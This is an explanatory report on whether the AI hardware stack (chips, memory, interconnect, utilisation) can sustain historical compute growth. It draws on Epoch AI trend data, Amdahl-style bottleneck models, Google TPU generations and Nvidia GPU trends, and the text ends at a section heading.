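# Whether scaling the whole AI stack together can sustain historical rates of progress

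## What is the AI stack, and how fast has it been growing?

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers find good values for the weights in a training run, which shows the network many examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. The largest run known to Epoch AI, an independent non-profit that tracks AI development, trained xAI's language model Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Nvidia's H100, the chip AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, does at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the eight-bit number format now common in AI. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run.

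Developers therefore use thousands of chips in the same run. The chips need memory, links to each other, storage that supplies the data, and software that divides the work and allocates the machines. Together, these layers make up the AI stack. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending and partly because of better hardware. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI also attributed about two-thirds of the gains in language models' performance over the preceding decade to larger scale. Future progress therefore depends heavily on whether the layers can keep growing at this pace.

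### One step of a training run

A scheduler is software that decides which job runs on which chips and when. Before a run starts, it reserves a group of chips for that run. The run then repeats one step many times.

A training step begins in storage, the drives and file systems that hold the data. For a language model, the data is text that engineers have cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turned into numbers. The run reads a new batch of this data and sends it to the chips.

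Parallelisation software splits the computation between chips. It gives different examples to different groups of chips. If the network is too big for one chip's memory, the software also splits the network, so that one chip handles the early stages and another the later ones, or several chips each hold a slice of the same matrix.

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Multiplying a weight matrix of *m* rows and *n* columns by a data matrix of *n* rows and *p* columns takes *mnp* multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 2*mnp* FLOP. Applying a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix to 1,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed would finish in a fifth of a millisecond, but only if the hundred million weights and the data arrive in time. They come from high-bandwidth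 memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from or write to this memory each second.

The chips run the batch forwards through the network to predict each next token. They compare the predictions with the real text and work backwards from the errors to compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how much, and in which direction, the error would change if that weight increased slightly. Each group of chips processes different examples and so computes different gradients. The groups exchange and average these gradients over the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips within a rack, across a building or between sites.

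The last stage is the correction, which in its simplest form changes every weight *w* with gradient *g* to *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small number the engineers choose. The next step starts from the new weights. Every so often the run also writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, to storage, so that it can resume from there if a chip or cable breaks.

The chips work in step, and a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data, for its memory or for its neighbours. This lowers utilisation, the share of peak speed that a job uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumed an average utilisation of 40% when estimating how large a machine each big run had needed. At 40%, Grok 4's computation would occupy 200,000 H100s for about ten weeks.

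Inference means running a finished model to produce output. It uses only the forward half of a training step, so the weights stay fixed. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, which tends to load memory more heavily than arithmetic units.

### Which rate is the historical one?

The AI stack's historical growth rate depends on what is measured. Researchers track what models can do, and Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But the stack itself supplies computing power, which can be measured for a single training run, a single site, or the whole world. Each has grown at a different rate.

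Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, covers single runs and the industry's quarterly chip sales. A separate Epoch AI series tracks the largest data centre, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the growth in all chips sold so far. Pilz and colleagues studied AI supercomputers, which they define as systems on one campus that can support the training of large models. Both they and Epoch AI often count in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak eight-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

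| What has grown | Period | Rate per year | Source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in frontier language-model training runs | Since 2020 | 5x | Epoch AI | 90% interval 4x to 6x |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x (about 6x in 2023) | Epoch AI | Most of the underlying sales estimates have intervals about 2x wide |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold to date | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.6x | Epoch AI | Same sales estimates |
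| Capacity of the largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x (doubling every seven months) | Epoch AI | 2.3x to 5.1x in simulations with noisy data |
| Performance of the ten leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5x | Pilz and colleagues | 90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x |

When people talk about how fast AI is scaling, they usually mean the computation used in training runs. At 5x a year, it doubles every 5.2 months, and the trend among the five largest models has risen about ten-thousandfold since 2020. The growth rate depends on which models are included and on the starting year. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 9.5x a year for all notable language models since 2017, because language models started small and were catching up with the rest of AI. For the ten largest language models after mid-2020, the rate was 5.0x, with a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.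 For the ten largest models of any kind after 2018, it was 4.2x, or 3.3x including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used far more computation than anything else of their day.

The same analysis checks its growth estimate against GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4x a year from there would predict a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5x would predict 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10²⁵. Extending the comparison to Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives average growth of about 4.3x a year since GPT-3. That is towards the lower end of Epoch's interval. The most recent estimates are the least reliable because developers seldom publish these figures.

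### One run against one machine

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute, a factor of four or five a year, for large runs since 2018. It found that the number of chips per run grew by 1.69x a year, the length of the run by 1.53x and the speed of each chip by 1.41x. Utilisation may have added another 1.1x, though only 22 models had an estimate for it. Longer runs will not remain a source of growth. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs and judges runs of much more than a year unlikely under current conditions. To sustain the same growth, developers would then have to enlarge their clusters faster than before, or spread a run over several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

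The distinction between a run and a machine also explains why supercomputers seem to lag behind the models they train. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they came into service. Performance rose 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6x a year. They cite a finding that the fastest machine on the Top500, the long-standing list of general supercomputers, improved by only 1.45x a year between 1994 and 2023.

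Up to 2025, the machines had kept pace with the training runs. Among company-owned systems, each counted at its fastest number format, performance grew 3.0x a year. Runs also lengthened by 1.4x a year, and together these give 4.2x, the annual growth in training computation that Epoch's researchers had found for 2018 to 2024. The speed that the largest runs required grew slightly faster than the machines' performance, at 3.4x a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest company machines also had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, not counting the experiments that precede a final run.

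The 2.5x estimate comes from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because companies disclose little, though governments tend to be more open. The growth rate also depends on the starting point. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, was large for its time, and xAI's Colossus, which led in March 2025, had a little over 50 times its performance, which works out to about 1.9x a year. Ownership of the machines changed over the same years. Company systems grew 2.7x a year and public ones 1.9x, so the combined trend understates the growth of company systems. Hardware cost rose 1.9x a year and power 2.0x. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if these trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

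### One site

Since then the largest sites have grown faster. Epoch AI's series starts in August 2024, when a Google site in Nebraska was the largest, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus reached 200,000 in February 2025, and sites built by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each later took the lead. Epoch's November 2026 dashboard lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, run by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the largest, at 1.5 million. That is nearly nineteen times the August 2024 figure, or growth of about 3.7x a year, which is slightly above the fitted 3.3x and well inside the range from the simulations.

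Epoch expects no site to have meaningfully more capacity than the current record holder until the second half of 2027. It expects a return to the trend around the start of 2028, when Meta plans to finish a site of 3.7 million H100-equivalents in Louisiana. If that date holds, growth from August 2024 to January 2028 will average 3.1x a year, including the flat stretch. But construction dates are delayed more often than they are brought forward, and the series contains only ten past records. Site capacity is also an imperfect measure of the compute available for a single training run, because an owner may divide one campus among many jobs or link several campuses for one run, although nobody has yet done the latter at the largest scale.

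### The whole world

Worldwide, the chips that companies sell in a quarter (a flow) are distinct from all the chips they have sold so far (a stock). The flow grew about 6x in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed a little further within that period, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the evidence statistically insignificant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

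After a surge in sales, the stock of a product grows faster than sales do, and its growth then slows towards the same rate. If sales in four successive years are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, a steady 2.5x a year, the stock is 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4 units, and grows by 3.5x, then 2.8x, then 2.6x. Something like this has happened with AI chips. An older Epoch estimate, reported in Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, had the stock growing 3.3x a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. In the year to the second quarter of 2026 it grew 2.6x, so the older figure overstates the current pace.

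Neither figure measures the number of chips in operation, because Epoch's sales data includes chips awaiting installation and doesn't subtract retired ones. Retirements should matter little while the stock is growing so fast.

Peak arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP/s (operations per second), also describes only one layer of the stack. Epoch has a newer index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long context already in memory. It depends on memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the world's capacity by this measure grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x) in the same year that peak speed grew 2.6x. The difference came from layers that FLOP/s leaves out, and most of it came from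 Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the peak speed. The index is calculated from chip specifications, and when Epoch tested it on one model, Kimi K3, the real throughput of Nvidia's GB300 chip was about half the predicted value. Epoch also expects the next generation to bring a smaller jump of about 2.2x per chip, compared with 8x from the H200 to the GB300.

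### What the rates become over five years

Small differences in yearly growth compound into very large ones. Over five years, computing power grows 3,125-fold at 5x per year and about 98-fold at 2.5x. The interval around the training-run figure, 4x to 6x per year, corresponds to growth of 1,024-fold to 7,776-fold over the same period.

The computing power used in a single training run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as runs get longer each year or use a larger share of the chips, and the leading companies have been taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, although roughly half of the 2025 total was used for inference. The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to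 6.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold by then. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the five probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power.

The largest training runs could therefore take up a larger share of the world's AI compute. At 40% utilisation, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training run would use about 0.2% of that. If the largest runs grow 5x a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5x, that share doubles annually. After five years it would be about 6%, which would be a very large commitment to one model but a possible one. After nine years a single run would need every AI chip in the world for a full year. Unless the supply of chips grows faster, growth in the largest runs must slow within a decade and eventually fall towards 2.5x a year.

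## Do gains in different layers multiply, or does the slowest layer set the pace?

Some gains in the AI stack multiply by definition. The computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the running time, times utilisation. A developer who doubles both the number of chips and the speed of each gets four times the computation in the same running time, as long as utilisation holds steady. Memory, links and storage affect the total only through utilisation. How much a slow layer reduces utilisation depends on how much of each training step it takes up and how much work engineers can shift to faster layers.

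### Amdahl's law for several layers

In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl argued against building machines from many processors. About 40% of executed instructions were "housekeeping" that managed data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years, and he thought this work had to run in sequence. A dedicated system might halve the housekeeping but would probably not cut it to a third. With that reduction, the machine could run at most five to seven times faster than its sequential rate, even if everything else took no time. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

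Amdahl put this argument in words, and later writers condensed it into a formula that extends easily to several layers. Suppose that layer *i* takes a share *fᵢ* of the time today and becomes *sᵢ* times faster. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

The denominator is the new running time as a fraction of the old one.

Take a training step that spends 75% of its time on arithmetic, 15% on the interconnect and 10% on memory. These shares are only illustrative. Over six years, let arithmetic become 27x faster, links 2.74x and memory 4.1x, which is what the average pace of the past two decades would produce (3x, 1.4x and 1.6x every two years). The new time is

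0.75/27 + 0.15/2.74 + 0.10/4.1 = 0.0278 + 0.0547 + 0.0244 = 0.1069

and the whole step becomes about 9.4x faster, not 27x.

Arithmetic now takes 26% of the time, memory 23% and the links 51%. If each layer improves by the same factor as before over the next six years, the whole step gets only another 4.0x faster, because the links take most of the time and improve most slowly. In the long run the gain approaches 2.74x every six years, or 1.18x a year.

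The formula also shows where to invest next. In the six-year example, doubling the speed of the links once more would raise the overall gain from 9.4x to 12.6x, as much as infinitely fast arithmetic would.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the layers take turns. Real chips overlap them, fetching the next data while computing with the current data. With perfect overlap, a step lasts as long as its slowest layer. The illustrative step would shrink from 0.75 of the original total, when arithmetic was the slowest layer, to 0.0547, when the links are the slowest. That is a gain of 13.7x, compared with 9.4x without overlap, but from then on faster arithmetic would not shorten the step.

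### Bigger problems change the shares

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories answered Amdahl in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His group had run three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors, and the sequential parts took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. For those shares, Amdahl's formula predicts a speed-up of about 110x to 200x, but Gustafson reported 1,016x to 1,021x.

The difference came from the size of the problem. Researchers with a bigger machine seldom run yesterday's problem faster. They refine the grid or simulate more time steps until the run takes about as long as before. The parallel work in Sandia's simulations grew almost exactly 1,024-fold, while program loading and other sequential parts stayed the same. Gustafson therefore measured speed-up against the time that a single processor would need for the enlarged problem. If *s′* is the sequential share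 of the time on the parallel machine and *N* the number of processors, the speed-up is

N + (1 − N) × s′

which for *N* = 1,024 and *s′* = 0.4% is about 1,020.

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) shows that Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are the same equation, with the sequential share of the time measured on one processor in Amdahl's and on many in Gustafson's. A sequential part that takes 0.4% of the time on 1,024 processors would take about four millionths of the time on one, because one processor would need much longer for the rest. Amdahl's formula gives a 1,020x speedup with the four-millionths share, the same as Gustafson's gives with 0.4%. Amdahl and Gustafson disagreed about whether users keep the problem size fixed when they get more processors.

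AI developers have not kept the problem size fixed, since their largest training runs grow every year. Larger matrix multiplications also use less data per operation. Multiplying an *m* by *n* matrix by an *n* by *p* matrix takes about 2*mnp* operations but involves only *mn* + *np* + *mp* numbers. If a developer triples all three dimensions, the arithmetic grows 27-fold and the data ninefold. The gradients that chips exchange also grow ninefold, since there is one for each weight.

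In the six-year example, the larger problem would take 0.75 units of time for arithmetic, as before, plus 0.49 for the links and 0.22 for memory. The hardware would do 27 times the work in 1.46 times the time, a gain of about 18x. That is about twice the 9.4x gain for an unchanged problem, but less than 27x.

This works less well for inference. When a model generates one token for one user, *p* is 1, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads from memory. Making the model larger doesn't improve this ratio of arithmetic to memory reads. Serving many users at once improves it because the chip can apply the same weights to all their tokens, but some users then wait longer.

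### Between strict complements and perfect substitutes

Economists have a formula that covers a wider range of cases. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to ask whether AI laboratories can make up for scarce computing power with more research labour. The same formula can describe layers of hardware. With the shares and speed-ups defined as before, it is

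S = (f₁s₁^ρ + f₂s₂^ρ + … + fₙsₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If memory bandwidth becomes 1% more expensive relative to arithmetic, a designer who minimises cost will use *σ*% less of it relative to arithmetic. When *σ* is zero, the designer can't change that ratio at all, because the layers are strict complements, like left and right shoes. When *σ* is very high, one layer can replace another almost freely. Amdahl's law is the case *σ* = 0.5. The table applies the formula to the six-year example.

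| Elasticity of substitution | Relation between the layers | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Strict complements | 2.7x |
| 0.5 | Amdahl's law | 9.4x |
| 1 | Gains combine as a weighted product | 15.9x |
| 2 | Good substitutes | 18.9x |
| Very large | Perfect substitutes | 21.1x |

The 2.7x for strict complements assumes that no layer starts with spare capacity, but the links in the overlap example started with plenty. Multiplying the three speed-ups would give about 300x, far more than any elasticity gives.

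Over longer periods, the most important factor is whether the elasticity is above or below 1. If it is below 1, growth of the whole stack eventually slows to the rate of the slowest layer, however fast the others improve, and if it is above 1, growth eventually approaches the rate of the fastest layer.

Whitfill and Wu's estimates concern research labour and computing power, not memory and links, but they illustrate how hard the elasticity is to measure. The same 27 yearly observations of four AI companies led to opposite conclusions depending on how they counted computing power. When they counted raw research computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, they got −0.10, which their model doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

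For hardware, the elasticity probably also depends on the time allowed for adjustment. A finished chip's proportions are fixed, so only software can shift work between its layers. Over the two or three years it takes to design and deploy a new chip, engineers can change the proportions too.

### How engineers trade one layer for another

Lower precision is the most widely useful of these trades. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so the same memory and links deliver twice as many numbers per second. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) presents 4-bit arithmetic on Google's newest training chip, TPU 8t, as a remedy for limited memory bandwidth. The 4-bit arithmetic also doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units and lets larger parts of a model fit into its fast on-chip memory.

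Lower precision speeds up arithmetic as much as data delivery, so it helps several layers at once without changing the balance between them. The gain is limited, because going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Not every number can shrink, either. TPU v2, Google's first training chip, multiplied in 16 bits but added up the results in 32.

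Engineers can also save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. The backward half of a training step needs the intermediate results of the forward half, and keeping them all can fill a chip's memory. In a network with 100 stages, the chip can keep every tenth result and recompute the others, ten at a time, when the backward pass reaches them. It then holds about 20 results at once instead of 100, but does roughly one extra forward pass. Because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, the step needs about a third more arithmetic in all. This is worthwhile when a chip has spare computing power but too little memory capacity, though it may help little when the chip is short of memory bandwidth.

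Sparse models shift the load the other way, from arithmetic to memory and communication. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. If a token uses 4 of 64 experts, those blocks need a sixteenth of the arithmetic, but all 64 still have to sit in memory. Chips also have to send each token to its experts, so any chip may need to reach any other. This reduces the load on the fastest-improving layer but adds to the load on the slowest, which makes sense only while arithmetic is still the bigger constraint.

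Google has already changed its hardware to handle the extra traffic. TPU 8i, the inference counterpart of TPU 8t, drops the grid-like network of earlier TPUs, in which each chip links directly only to its neighbours. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that a message between the most distant chips in a 1,024-chip grid needs 16 hops, and that the new layout cuts this to seven. TPU 8i also has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as the previous generation, so more of a conversation's working data can stay out of HBM.

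### Eight years of Google's training chips

Google has built training chips on the same basic design since 2017, which makes them a useful test of how the layers grow together. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations. All four authors work at Google, and the speeds they report are peak speeds, not measurements on real models. Google connects the chips into pods, groups that work as one supercomputer. The table uses the paper's figures, with link bandwidth counted in one direction and speeds given for 16-bit arithmetic throughout. TFLOP/s means trillions of operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is a million TFLOP/s.

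| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v3 (2018) | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) | Change, v2 to Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip, TFLOP/s | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 | 50x |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 | 36x |
| Peak speed per pod, exaFLOP/s | 0.012 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 | 1,800x |
| Memory bandwidth per chip, GB/s | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 | 10x |
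| Link bandwidth per chip, GB/s | 248 | 280 | 300 | 600 | 600 | 2.4x |
| On-chip memory, MiB | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 128 | 4x |
| Pod power, relative to v2 | 1 | 5.6 | 20 | 67 | 123 | 123x |
| Memory bytes per 1,000 FLOP | 15.2 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.8x lower |
| Link bytes per 1,000 FLOP | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 21x lower |

Jouppi and colleagues highlight a 3,600x rise in the peak speed of a pod. That figure compares TPU v2's 16-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed, and Ironwood is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. The rise is about 1,800x if both are measured in 16 bits. Ironwood was the first TPU with native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips. Developers who can train in 8 bits do get the extra speed, but the 3,600x figure counts a one-off change of format as growth.

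The paper also contains two errors. Jouppi and colleagues describe the 3,600x rise as annual growth of "nearly 100%", but doubling every year for eight years would yield only 256x. A 3,600x rise means growth of about 180% a year, or 2.8x, and the like-for-like 1,800x means about 2.55x a year. Their table also lists pod memory as 4 to 1,769 petabytes, but the unit should be terabytes, since their text gives Ironwood 1.77 petabytes.

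The like-for-like gain comes from using 36 times as many chips and making each chip 50 times as fast, with each factor contributing about 1.6x a year. Pilz and colleagues found the same split, and almost the same overall growth rate, among the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025. Google's pods have therefore grown at about the industry's rate, and nearly half of their growth came from connecting more chips.

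The other layers improved more slowly. Memory bandwidth per chip rose about 10x, partly because Ironwood has eight stacks of HBM where TPU v2 had two or four (the paper gives both numbers). Speed per chip rose 50x, so each operation now has about a fifth as much memory bandwidth. In the paper's 8-bit comparison, bandwidth per operation falls nearly tenfold in bytes, but each number takes half as many bytes. Measured in numbers instead of bytes, it falls 4.8x in either format. TPU v2 could do about 130 operations for each number it read from memory, and Ironwood can do about 630.

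Links fell further behind. Link bandwidth per chip rose 2.4x, all of it by 2023. Bisection bandwidth, the traffic that can cross a line dividing the pod into two equal halves, rose 39x for the whole pod. But the pod has 36 times as many chips, so bisection bandwidth per chip barely rose, from 7.8 to 8.3 GB/s.

With the same illustrative shares as before, Amdahl's formula combines the gains in arithmetic (50x), links (2.4x) and memory (10x) into an overall gain of about 11.5x per chip. The pod has 36 times as many chips, so its total gain is about 420x, or 2.1x a year instead of 2.55x. This is a rough guess at the speedup for a fixed 2017 workload, and it assumes that connecting more chips adds no waiting.

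Google's workload did not stay fixed, however. In 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of its neural-network computation. By 2026, Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, made up 74%. Google's researchers had introduced them in 2017. No benchmark in the paper runs one model on all five generations, so the real gain lies between the Amdahl estimate and the peak figure.

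The balance between layers is partly a choice. From TPU v4 to v5p, Google raised memory bandwidth faster than arithmetic. Nvidia did something similar with its Blackwell chips, which added more to the world's inference capacity than to its peak speed.

TPU 8t, which Google announced in April 2026, changed the balance again. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google claims nearly 3x the compute performance per pod of Ironwood. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* specifies that the new pod's 121 exaFLOP/s are in 4-bit numbers, while Ironwood's 42.5 were in 8-bit. If 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 8-bit, as Gupta and Mugazambi's description implies, the like-for-like gain is about 1.4x.

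Google doubled the bandwidth of the links but let memory bandwidth fall by 11.5%. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports an analysis that attributes the drop to slower memory, chosen to improve manufacturing yield and lower the cost per chip. For 8-bit operations, memory bandwidth fell from about 1.6 bytes per 1,000 operations to 1.0. The link upgrade fits Amdahl's advice to spend on the slowest layer, but the memory downgrade suggests cost can override that advice.

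### The accelerator wall

Arithmetic has improved faster than the other layers so far, but that may not last. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) asked how much of the progress in specialised chips came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip of a given size, power and manufacturing generation could physically do. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the gain expected from its transistors alone. The result, which they called the chip specialisation return, measures how well designers used the transistors they had.

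In most cases the specialisation return, the gain left after accounting for better transistors, had barely risen. Chips built to mine Bitcoin improved 510x in speed per unit of area, with a factor of 307 coming from better transistors and about 1.7 from design. Graphics processors ran video games 13 to 16 times faster, with a specialisation return of 1.0x to 1.6x. Design brought large gains only once, when an industry first moved from general processors to specialised ones. After that, there are only so many ways to lay out a fixed calculation, and adding parallel units takes more transistors.

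Neural networks were a partial exception. On FPGAs, chips that users can rewire, the specialisation return had improved by up to 6x, though not among the fastest designs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this to level off as the field matured, and projected that these chips would get only 2.1x to 3.4x faster. They assumed that manufacturing would stop at 5 nanometres, the finest process on the roadmap they used. Chipmakers have since reached 3 nanometres, so the projected ceiling was too low, but the split of gains between design and transistors doesn't depend on that assumption.

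Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs have "hurdled" the wall, citing the 3,600x gain. But Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote about single chips, so the 36x from larger pods doesn't contradict their argument, and another 2x came from switching to 8 bits. The remaining 50x per chip does show that progress continued well after the first couple of generations, when Fuchs and Wentzlaff predict that transistors become the main source of gains. It doesn't show that better design was responsible. Jouppi and colleagues themselves describe the TPU's evolution as mainly one of scale and number of components, made possible by denser logic. Adding more parts to the same design is close to what Fuchs and Wentzlaff described.

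Lu offers a reason why the TPU didn't become obsolete when its workload changed. His model divides a chip between specialised circuits, which are *R* times as efficient but handle only work that gains nothing from more computing power, and programmable circuits, which handle the rest. If *S* is the share of the work that keeps gaining from more computing power, specialised circuits are worth including only when *R* exceeds 1/(1 − *S*). At *S* = 50% and *R* = 10, the best design gives them a sixth of the chip and cuts running time by 20%. At *S* = 90%, they are worth including only if they are more than ten times as efficient. TPUs fit this account because Google designed them for matrix arithmetic in general rather than for one kind of network.

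Lu's model is purely theoretical, and its conclusion depends on what he counts as programmable. He includes the TPU's matrix units, although they are highly specialised compared with an ordinary processor. The model explains how a stable design could survive the arrival of Transformers, but not where the 50x came from.

Settling that would require dividing the 50x by the growth in transistors per chip, but Jouppi and colleagues don't report transistor counts. They do report that Ironwood uses two computing dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and their figures for pod power and pod size imply that each chip draws about 3.4 times as much power as in 2017. Part of the gain per chip therefore came from using more silicon and electricity.

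## Has memory kept up with processor speed?

For more than three decades, processor speed has grown faster than memory speed. Computer scientists call the result the memory wall, a term William Wulf and Sally McKee coined in 1995. Suppose, they argued, that a processor finds 80% of its data in the small, fast memory on the chip and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock ticks, the fetches average more than one tick per operation. A processor that can do one operation per tick then waits for data, and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

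Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth rose about 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips about 30-fold. These increases correspond to 3.0x, 1.6x and 1.4x every two years, the rates used in the Amdahl example. Every two years between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models grew 410x, while the memory capacity of one accelerator only doubled. The researchers concluded that memory had overtaken arithmetic as the main bottleneck, particularly for inference.

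### Nvidia's chips up to 2025

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s through 2025. Most AI developers use these chips. The table converts the study's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Property of the chip | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years | 1.62x |
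| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years | 1.51x |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 2.05 to 3.79 years | 1.20x to 1.40x |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years | 1.23x |
| Release price | 5.03 years | 1.15x |
| Power | 15 years | 1.05x |

At these rates, the memory bandwidth available for each 16-bit operation halves about every two and a half years, despite Nvidia's switch to HBM in 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit that switch with increasing the size and speed of its chips' memory.

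How fast bandwidth per operation declines depends on which chips a study includes. Del Sozzo and colleagues look only at Nvidia's data-centre products, and they criticise earlier studies for giving too much weight to hardware that few people use. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, bandwidth per operation halves about every five years. Over a decade, the gap between arithmetic and memory would widen about 16-fold at the Nvidia rates and less than fourfold at Epoch's, so it is much clearer that memory is falling behind than how fast.

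Prices make the lag more serious. If the rates in the table all describe the same chips, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar doubled every two years, while memory bandwidth per dollar doubled only about every ten. Bandwidth per watt doubled in a little over four years.

### The roofline rule

How much a shortage of bandwidth matters depends on the job. Engineers estimate it with the roofline rule, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends for checking how well a chip suits a workload:

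attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of arithmetic operations a job does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Attainable speed rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat.

*Chip Specifications*, a table from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many, 1,979 trillion, on 8-bit numbers. Dividing 1,979 by 3.35 gives about 590 operations per byte of memory traffic, and any 8-bit job that does fewer leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

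Large matrix multiplications easily exceed this threshold. Multiplying a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix by 1,000 tokens takes 200 billion operations. The chip reads 100 million weights and 10 million input numbers, and it writes 10 million results. At one byte each, that is 120 million bytes, or about 1,700 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Multiplying the same matrix by one token takes only about two operations per byte.

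### Generating text for one user

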